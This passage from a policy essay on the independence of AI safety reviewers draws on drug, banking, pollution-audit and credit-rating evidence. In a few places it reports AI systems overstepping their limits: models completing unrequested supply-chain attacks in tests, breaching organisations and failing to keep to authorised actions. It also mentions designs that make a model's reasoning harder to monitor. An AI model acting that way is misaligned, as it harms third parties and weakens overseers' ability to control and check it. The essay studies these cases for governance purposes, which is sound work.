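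A company has a reason to promise less where breaking a promise can lead to a penalty. OpenAI has not dropped the voluntary framework, and it paused some training and testing when its new model Astra approached the critical level for cyberattacks. But if OpenAI later ignored a promise it had made only in that framework, its reviewers could not warn managers of a penalty under SB 53.

The voluntary framework was also incomplete. OpenAI had planned to work out safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI classed Astra as critical for cyberattacks before it had worked out those safeguards, and had to devise protections as it went along. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework, but until it did, its reviewers had no agreed standard for judging whether those protections were good enough.

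### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Reviewers who lose an argument inside a company may want to consult outsiders. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

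Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

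Wang said OpenAI gave a different reason, her access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that she had received the access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. They said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she reported it within minutes.

OpenAI disputes their account. Its research leaders said an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied that OpenAI dismisses anyone for raising concerns. The company also told KJZZ that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluator.

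The dismissals followed a leak to a news site, which reported on 1 September that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by *Hindustan Times*, describes how OpenAI's security staff then questioned the three researchers and asked to see their phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear on the app Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. All three denied sharing confidential information outside the company.

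AI model designs are valuable, and a company can reasonably dismiss someone who leaks them. Anthropic keeps its model designs from METR's staff, even though it has given them much the same access as its own employees. But Korbak and Balesni had been arguing inside OpenAI against designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak believes this was the real reason for his dismissal, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

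The public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right. It would help to know exactly what OpenAI believes each researcher disclosed, what its rules were at the time, and whether it dismissed employees outside the safety teams for similar conduct. OpenAI may have legal reasons to keep some of this private, but its silence makes it hard for other employees to interpret the dismissals.

Even a justified dismissal can discourage other reviewers if they do not know what it was for. An employee who is unsure which conversations with METR are allowed may avoid all of them. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and in November it signed agreements with four outside assessors.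 But the blogger thezvi thought these gave less access than Altman had promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

### What whistleblower law protects

SB 53 gives legal protection to some internal reviewers: employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

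SB 53 does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients, so a reviewer who takes a concern to METR has weaker protection than one who takes it to the attorney general, even if METR is better able to understand it. The law also requires the danger to be specific and catastrophic. Someone who worries that models are gradually becoming harder to monitor might struggle to show that their concern qualifies.

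Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, and EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But much of what worries safety researchers is legal, because legislators have let companies set many of their own standards.

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for speaking up, so these cases often depend on who has to prove the reason. Under SB 53, employees must first show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps employees who can prove they made a formal report much more than those who raised concerns only in meetings and private messages.

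### What reviewers lose when they stand apart

Companies can reasonably reply to demands for more separation that reviewers need to be close to the work to understand it. Axios reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta have all spread safety staff across the company, arguing that this works better than one isolated team. A tester who works beside the engineers can see problems early and suggest changes while they are still easy to make, and engineers may listen more readily to a colleague who understands their problem.

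Critics reply that a dedicated team is more likely to get resources and a place in important decisions. OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. This does not prove that the company does less safety work, because many of the staff moved to other teams. But once safety staff are spread across a company, outsiders can't count them as easily, and each may answer to a manager with a product to launch.

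The breach gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' messages in May, long before any outsider could have, but being close to the work was not enough for them to recognise the danger.

An independent reviewer also needs influence. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then had full control of the company, dismissed Altman. Transformer reports that about 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that he return and the board resign, and he was soon back in charge. The board could not run the company without its staff. A safety committee that halted an important release could meet the same resistance if employees did not trust its reasons.

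Safety experts have made different choices about where they can do the most good. Miles Brundage, later lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in October 2024 partly because he wanted to be less biased and thought his research would have more effect from outside, according to NBC Los Angeles. Leaving meant giving up inside information. Christiano has joined OpenAI's committee despite his doubts about the industry, because he thinks the company could significantly reduce the risk if it acts well. In doing so, he has taken on some responsibility for decisions he may not be able to control.

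A company can give reviewers access without giving them the same financial interests as its other staff. It could pay them a fixed salary with no shares, let only the safety committee promote or dismiss them, and still give them desks beside the engineers. The salary would have to be high, because AI researchers have well-paid alternatives. Reviewers might come to sympathise with the engineers, but they would not need the engineers' approval to keep their jobs.

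OpenAI's restructuring terms already give the committee's chair access to the company's board without a seat on it. Not For Private Gain has asked for full-time staff and expert consultants to support the committee. Such staff could have read the incident reports in the two weeks between 27 June and the attack on Hugging Face, and the committee could have told OpenAI to stop the evaluations. It is impossible to know whether they would have understood the warnings better than OpenAI's own employees did.

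## Whether reviewers refuse too much or approve too much

A reviewer rarely knows whether an AI model is dangerous, but can estimate the probability, *p*. Let *A* be the cost of a false approval and *R* the cost of a false refusal. Approving the model costs *pA* on average and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*R*, so the reviewer should refuse when

*p* > *R*/(*R* + *A*)

If a false approval harms the public nine times as much as a false refusal, reviewers should refuse a system when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Reviewers who care only about their own careers will use the same formula, but with the blame they expect for each error instead of the harm to the public.

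| Whose costs | False refusal | False approval | Refuse when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public's | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| A reviewer who gets nearly all the blame for accidents and hardly any for delays | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| A reviewer who gets equal blame for accidents and delays | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The two reviewers are equally selfish and may be equally skilled. The one who fears accidents will refuse a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, although the public would be better off with it. The one under equal pressure from both sides will approve a model with a 30% chance, which is risky enough that the public would be better off without it. We therefore can't predict which mistake reviewers will make just from knowing that they are self-interested; we also need to know who blames them and for what.

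Even a reviewer who uses the right threshold will approve some dangerous models. Suppose refusing a safe model does one unit of harm, approving a dangerous one does nine, and 100 models each have an 8% chance of being dangerous. Approving them all would let through about eight dangerous models and do about 72 units of harm, while refusing them all would do about 92. A few bad approvals are therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is too lenient.

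### Drugs that never went on sale

Other critics of the FDA share Henry Miller's view that it refuses too much because its officials risk more by approving a harmful drug than by delaying a good one. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay from the American free-market group FEE, places patients who die for lack of a good drug in an "invisible graveyard" because nobody can tell who they were.

Much of the early evidence comes from a 1962 law. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to block it. Congress removed the time limit and also required companies to prove that the drug worked. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

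Something else might have caused the fall, so Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how many new drugs companies would introduce, based on the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if the law had not changed. The United States also fell behind Britain, introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but about half as many in 1966–71.

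Consumers would have lost little if the missing drugs were useless. To check this, Peltzman compared ordinary buyers with hospitals, where expert committees often choose the drugs and might be better at spotting useless ones. Hospitals bought fewer of the new drugs at first, but the experts came to largely agree with ordinary buyers. Within four years, the new drugs' share of hospital sales had doubled from about 6% to 12%, while their share of other sales stayed near 14%.

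Evaluations by the American Medical Association gave the law more support. Its experts doubted the value of 16 of the 80 drugs they evaluated from 1960 to 1962, or thought a cheaper drug would do as well. They said the same of only 9 of the 94 they evaluated from 1964 to 1970. Peltzman did not accept this as evidence that the law had screened out bad drugs, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. But the rate had halved, and others might reasonably find that more convincing than he did.

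However, consumers lost much more than they saved. Peltzman estimated that they lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from the missing drugs and another $50 million from weaker price competition. Even on pessimistic assumptions about the old drugs, they saved less than $75 million on useless ones. The net loss was comparable to a 5–10% tax on their drug spending. These figures leave out drug safety, which Peltzman studied separately and thought made the loss larger.

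The study is good evidence that a safety law can do more harm than good, but weak evidence about officials' motives. Congress chose the stricter rule, FDA reviewers had to apply it whether or not they feared blame, and companies decided which drugs were no longer worth developing. Peltzman thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same data.

### One standard of proof for every disease

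Reviewers can also demand too much or too little proof. Companies usually design drug trials so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which chance would do patients the least harm. By their calculation, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, where the least harmful chance was 23.9% to 27.8%, and too lax for prostate cancer, where it was 1.2% to 1.5%.

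*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version, sets out the method in detail. It measures the harm of approving a useless drug by the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment, which it puts at 0.07 on a scale where death counts as 1. The harm of refusing an effective drug is the severity of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

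With these figures, the formula gives a threshold of 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07) for pancreatic cancer, so a regulator should refuse a drug only if it is more than 91% likely to be useless. For prostate cancer, the threshold is about 42%. A pancreatic cancer drug needs much weaker proof because its patients have so little to lose.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of a useless drug passing (2015 version) |
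|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The 2.5% standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases that Montazerhodjat and Lo studied and too lax for the other five. But those five, which include diabetes and breast cancer, account for about three-quarters of the cases.

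FEE presented these results as evidence that the FDA is "far too conservative". Montazerhodjat and Lo were more careful, and called such criticism "uninformed and vacuous" unless the critic says how much harm the disease does. The results fit poorly with the theory that officials mainly fear blame for bad approvals, since such officials would be too strict about prostate cancer too. Convention may explain the results better, since Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the usual standards of proof to other industries, particularly manufacturing, where inspectors used them to test the quality of goods.

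The exact percentages depend on rough assumptions, for example that half of the drugs in trials work and that useless drugs do the same harm whatever the disease. But the general point probably applies to AI as well. If a model that helps chemists find new medicines and a model that writes advertisements are equally likely to be dangerous, refusing the first does the public more harm, so a single threshold would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

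### Approvals just before a deadline

The FDA has also faced pressure to work quickly. Since 1992 it has collected fees from drug companies in return for promising to decide on most applications by a deadline. Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months in 1997 and kept a 6-month deadline for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine. Critics feared that the fees would make the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulates.

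In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied whether drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were less safe. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures a few months later. Of 88 drugs approved just before a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received the FDA's most serious type of warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

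Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors could change the result a lot. Carpenter admitted that the original study had missed four or five warnings, and said many were also missing from the FDA's own records.

In a larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that FDA decisions pile up before deadlines, and again linked time pressure to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis contained clear data errors and ignored other obvious explanations. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had an interest in defending the agency, but that does not make the criticism wrong.

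Even if the link is real, it may not mean that the reviewers were too lenient. Difficult applications take longer, so more of them are still undecided near the deadline. Some drugs with serious warnings still do more good than harm. Reviewers who run out of time could also refuse the drug, since a deadline only requires a decision. They would lean towards approval only if a refusal were harder to defend, perhaps because the company would contest it.

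### Two examiners for the same bank

Bank supervision offers a cleaner comparison. In the United States, state and federal examiners take turns to inspect many of the same banks, on a schedule set by law. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the ratings that the two groups gave to each bank. Their study covered state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

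The later version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then reversed some of these cuts. Both groups examined the same banks, so the state examiners were not more generous simply because their banks were safer.

This comparison alone cannot show whether state examiners were too lenient or federal examiners too strict. But Agarwal and colleagues also found that the more lenient a bank's state examiners were compared with its federal ones, the more likely the bank was to get into severe trouble later. This suggests that the federal examiners were seeing real problems.

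The researchers found that state examiners were more lenient because they cared more about the local economy and had less money and expertise. They found no sign that the examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs in banking. The examiners may have set *R* higher in the formula because a bank with a poor rating might lend less to local businesses, and *A* lower because federal deposit insurance spreads much of the cost of a bank failure across the country. An AI agency could make the same mistake without corruption if it gave full weight to jobs at its own country's AI companies and less weight to harm abroad.

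### Keeping complaints down

Officials may also approve too much because they dislike complaints. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) studied the American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. If an electricity company's costs fall, the commission can review its prices and cut them. But the company will publicise any mistake in the review, while customers are unlikely to notice if no review takes place. Commissioners who will soon need another job may therefore leave prices alone, even if they would like customers to pay less.

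This temptation should be greater when commissioners serve short terms, because they will be looking for work sooner. Leaver's 2009 version, *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, found that states with longer terms held more price reviews and had lower household bills. If companies slowly won commissioners over, longer terms should have led to higher bills.

States with longer terms may differ in other ways that affect prices, so the evidence is not conclusive. If Leaver is right, though, short terms are a bad way to protect an AI safety agency from capture. Officials would have less time to become friendly with developers, but they would also have more reason to avoid upsetting them.

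People keep quiet about mistakes in their favour, as in Prendergast's example of the shop assistant, so complaints are a poor guide to an official's work even when every complaint is justified. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003), officials can avoid complaints by giving people what they ask for, whether or not they should have it.

Suppose an agency reviews 100 AI models, of which 20 are dangerous. A fairly good reviewer misjudges a tenth of the safe models and a tenth of the dangerous ones, which means eight false refusals and two false approvals. The agency's managers receive eight complaints, all justified. A reviewer who approves everything makes 20 false approvals but receives no complaints, so managers who judge reviewers by complaints would promote the worse one.

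Prendergast found that a sensible agency might respond by ignoring some justified complaints, taking longer over decisions, checking more cases than seems necessary, and biasing its oversight against applicants. These look like ordinary bureaucratic failings. So an AI safety agency that is slow and dismisses developers' protests may still be a good one. To find out, its managers would have to check approvals that nobody complained about.

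Complaints can also push reviewers to refuse. Patients harmed by a bad drug complain, and their doctors can often identify the drug. But someone who loses their savings to criminals may never learn that the criminals used an AI model, or which one. Reviewers of AI models may therefore hear mostly from developers until an accident has an obvious cause, as the Hugging Face breach did, and then face sudden pressure to refuse.

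### Which AI models companies have held back

AI companies made several cautious decisions in 2026, but only a few were refusals. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex but treated it as having a "High" level of cyber capability, which the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes as a precaution.

The formula helps to judge precautions like this, which usually cost much less than a refusal. If extra safeguards cost 0.1 instead of 1 and remove the danger completely, then with *A* at 9 they are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above about 1%. A company could be right to add safeguards to a model that has only a 2% chance of being dangerous, even though most such precautions would turn out to be unnecessary.

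Outside tests gave some support to OpenAI's decision to class Astra as critical for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack by tampering with software that other systems relied on, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These results don't settle whether OpenAI was right to release Astra with safeguards.

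In June, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for help with new chemical or biological weapons, although it wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If that decision was too permissive, the public may never find out, because Anthropic's safeguards might prevent any harm.

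Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said this while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down, so he had a reason to publicise the delay.

The clearest refusal came later that month, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Reuters reported this on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

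OpenAI gave up revenue by shelving the model, at least for a while, so commercial pressure does not always lead to approval. But the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI puts the public first, because it might have made sense for profit alone. Businesses do not want to buy an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, and this fault would have hurt OpenAI's customers as well as other people.

Fear of blame may also have played a part. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the breach of Hugging Face, when another accident would have brought it far more criticism than the first. Its reviewers would have made the same decision whether they thought the model more dangerous than earlier ones or had become less willing to accept the same danger.

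### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

Researchers would need a list of refusals to work out how often reviewers wrongly refuse AI models, but no public list exists. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the committee had requested two delays, but did not say which models they affected. Companies can announce the delays that make them look responsible and keep quiet about the rest. They also have no duty to report every warning that managers considered and dismissed.

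Even a full list of the models that companies held back would not be enough to show whether reviewers refuse too much. A company that holds back a model will often change it before release, so a safe launch later would not prove that the original was safe.

False approvals are in principle easier to observe than false refusals, but the best-known accidents of 2026, like the Hugging Face breach, happened during testing rather than after a release. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These accidents are evidence of poor decisions about testing, but they are little evidence of how often reviewers approve dangerous products.

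People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Suppose a reviewer refuses a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous. Someone who thinks a false approval is nine times as bad as a false refusal will call this too cautious, because they would refuse a model only if the chance were above 10%. If they thought a false approval was 999 times as bad, their threshold would be 0.1% and they would call the refusal correct. Montazerhodjat and Lo could estimate how bad each error was from national health data, but nobody has comparable data for frontier AI.

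Researchers might learn more from comparisons like those in the drug and banking studies. If one company withheld a model and a rival released a similar one without harm, the refusal would look less justified. Peltzman used British drugs to judge American law in a similar way. But two models with the same skills can behave differently, and OpenAI's concern about GPT-6.1 Astra was its behavior.

Comparing reviewers may be more practical. The British and American AI institutes test models from some of the same developers. If both recorded a verdict on each model before its release, researchers could see which institute was stricter, as they did with state and federal bank examiners. They would still need to know what happened to the models afterwards to tell which institute was right.

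## Whether findings change with who chooses and pays the reviewer

State and federal examiners rated the same banks differently, but they differed in expertise and local loyalties as well as funding. To isolate the effect of money, researchers would have to change who chooses and pays some reviewers and keep the same arrangement for the others. Four economists did this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

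### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court set up a scheme that requires highly polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred auditors from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator remove an auditor's certificate for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

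Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. They studied 473 plants, left 240 under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
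- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported illegal levels of airborne particles at only 7% of plants. When the colleges took their own readings, 59% of plants were over the limit. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

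| System | Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | Repeat readings at 75–100% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants under the new one. Their reports to the regulator depended on who had chosen and paid them and on whether anyone would check, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

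About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and roughly halves if the top 1% of readings are capped. Most of the reduction was in water pollution.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Better auditing changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

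### Why the experiment cannot pick out one ingredient

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central pool, the repeat readings or the bonus for accuracy. Duflo and her colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they thought some changes would do little alone. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could take a higher fee and still report inaccurately. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some checks.

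There is weaker evidence about two parts of the new system, accuracy-based pay and repeat readings. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, but jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors also became more accurate at plants in the old system after the colleges repeated some of the auditors' readings there. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else may have caused the changes.

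Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the results. Auditors in the new system received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than other auditors, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all. An auditor who cared only about this year's profit would therefore, on average, have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings.

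The regulator later adopted most of the changes tested in the experiment. It approved random allocation, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development policy. The experiment lasted only two years, and its designers warned that auditors and the people checking them might eventually collude.

AI companies differ from textile plants in ways that affect how far the result applies to them. An engineer can measure the particles in a chimney again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether an AI model is likely to deceive its developer. The law also required Gujarat's plants to submit an audit, and the regulator could close those that refused. Even so, the experiment is the best evidence that findings can depend on who chooses and pays the reviewer, because it assigned plants to the new system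 at random.

### Customers who can go elsewhere

Credit-rating agencies, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, offer a second test. They used to charge investors, who want accurate ratings, but now mostly charge borrowers, who want high ones. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to match, chiefly for bonds that were likely to bring it larger fees or came from weaker borrowers.

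A higher rating could still be the more accurate one, but Duflo and her colleagues cite evidence against this from Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams at a single agency. The internal team that monitored existing ratings judged complex loan products more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the difference between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Duflo and her colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies disagreed more about companies where the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

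More competition among reviewers can make this worse. In 2011 Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied what happened as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well. Investors might have gained from a third opinion, but borrowers paid for the ratings and could choose the most lenient agency.

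Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2013 among garages that test vehicle emissions in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more of the vehicles they tested and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they failed. The state limited what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways to attract customers. Areas with many garages may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment.

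Most AI developers can release a model whatever an outside evaluator concludes, unlike drivers, who must pass an inspection to keep a car on the road. Some developers will want an evaluator to find faults before their customers do. The pressure for leniency would grow if a favourable finding became valuable in itself, for example by helping a developer in court, as audits may under the new state laws on independent verification organisations. Adding more evaluators would not relieve that pressure if developers could still choose among them.

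### Future employers

A company may influence a reviewer it has never paid if it might one day hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners, many of whom leave to work for firms that file patent applications. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them and to other firms where they might have found work. The extra patents tended to be of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

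The result held even for applications randomly assigned to examiners, so it can't be explained by firms sending their work to sympathetic examiners. Random assignment prevents a company from choosing its reviewer, but the reviewer can still want a job there.

In 2015, Ed deHaan and colleagues found the opposite pattern among lawyers who bring cases for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The prospect of a job at a private law firm generally seemed to make them enforce the law more aggressively. Firms that defend companies against the Commission may want to hire lawyers who have shown they know how to win such cases.

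The two results fit the career-concerns theory, in which officials work hard on whatever future employers can see. A strong prosecution shows a lawyer's skill, but correctly refusing a patent shows little of an examiner's skill and annoys the applicant. The work of AI evaluators resembles both. An evaluator who finds a dangerous fault that everyone else missed shows skill, and a rival developer might offer them a job. But evaluators also have to decide how alarming the fault is, whether the developer's explanation is convincing and what to put in the summary. A harsh judgement on these points shows less skill and may offend a possible employer. Any bias towards the companies may therefore affect how evaluators interpret faults more than how hard they look for them.

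AI companies can afford to hire their critics. Hashim (2026) reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics was between $80,000 and $124,000, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earned nearly three times as much. Several prominent academics had recently joined AI companies, and Dean Ball, whose private governance proposal led to Fathom's model law, had joined OpenAI. Hashim compared these moves to the revolving door between regulators and industry, although Ball's own reason was that people have to be inside a company to understand its most important decisions.

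### Who pays AI evaluators

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, does not take payment for its risk assessments. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model. METR also uses the access and tokens for its own research and engineering, so it benefits from them beyond the assessments.

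Donations pay for most of the rest and have grown quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had fewer than 50 full-time staff. An organisation with that much donated money can afford to lose a developer's business much more easily than an auditor that depends on fees.

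Anthropic uses evaluators of both kinds. It pays directly for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards from inside Anthropic. It said it did this because the work was urgent and there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. CNBC reported that Anthropic thinks the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term.

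Donors can have interests too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced links between AI companies and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, many of them connected to effective altruism, a movement that has put a great deal of money into AI safety. These charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the charities had set up the groups that checked them for pollution.

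It is hard to say which way such money would push an evaluator. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer reassuring reports about the company. A donor who gives to AI safety out of fear of a catastrophe might prefer alarming ones, and an evaluator that found little to worry about might struggle to raise money. Bak-Coleman argues that independence depends on whether a reasonable outsider would trust the evaluator, a test he takes from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. His argument does not depend on a donor having changed any finding.

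### Standards of independence

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to define what independence requires. In an open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 people set out five conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies:

1. Evaluators control what they write, and no AI company owns them, does other significant business with them or makes their pay depend on what they find.
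2. Each company admits several evaluating organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. The company does not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on funding even if they reach them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior staff who assess similar risks, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

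The letter refers to a longer standard, AEF-1, as one example of how to put such conditions into practice. Evaluators who follow it answer a checklist about their independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in the checklist. One question is whether any evaluator "simultaneously" works for the company under review or a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last month or expects to join it next month can answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

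Bak-Coleman writes that while METR was assessing Anthropic in 2026, one of the evaluators was discussing a job there, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. He took this from METR's own published disclosures, so METR had not hidden the talks. He also cites a METR report that covered OpenAI. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI contributed to the report, which METR omitted from its checklist.

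AEF-1 also prohibits control by the company under review, but has no equivalent rule for competitors. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still owns the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would still allow it to do the work. A reviewer with ties to a competitor might be too severe or leak the reviewed company's secrets. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology handle a similar problem by letting experts with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

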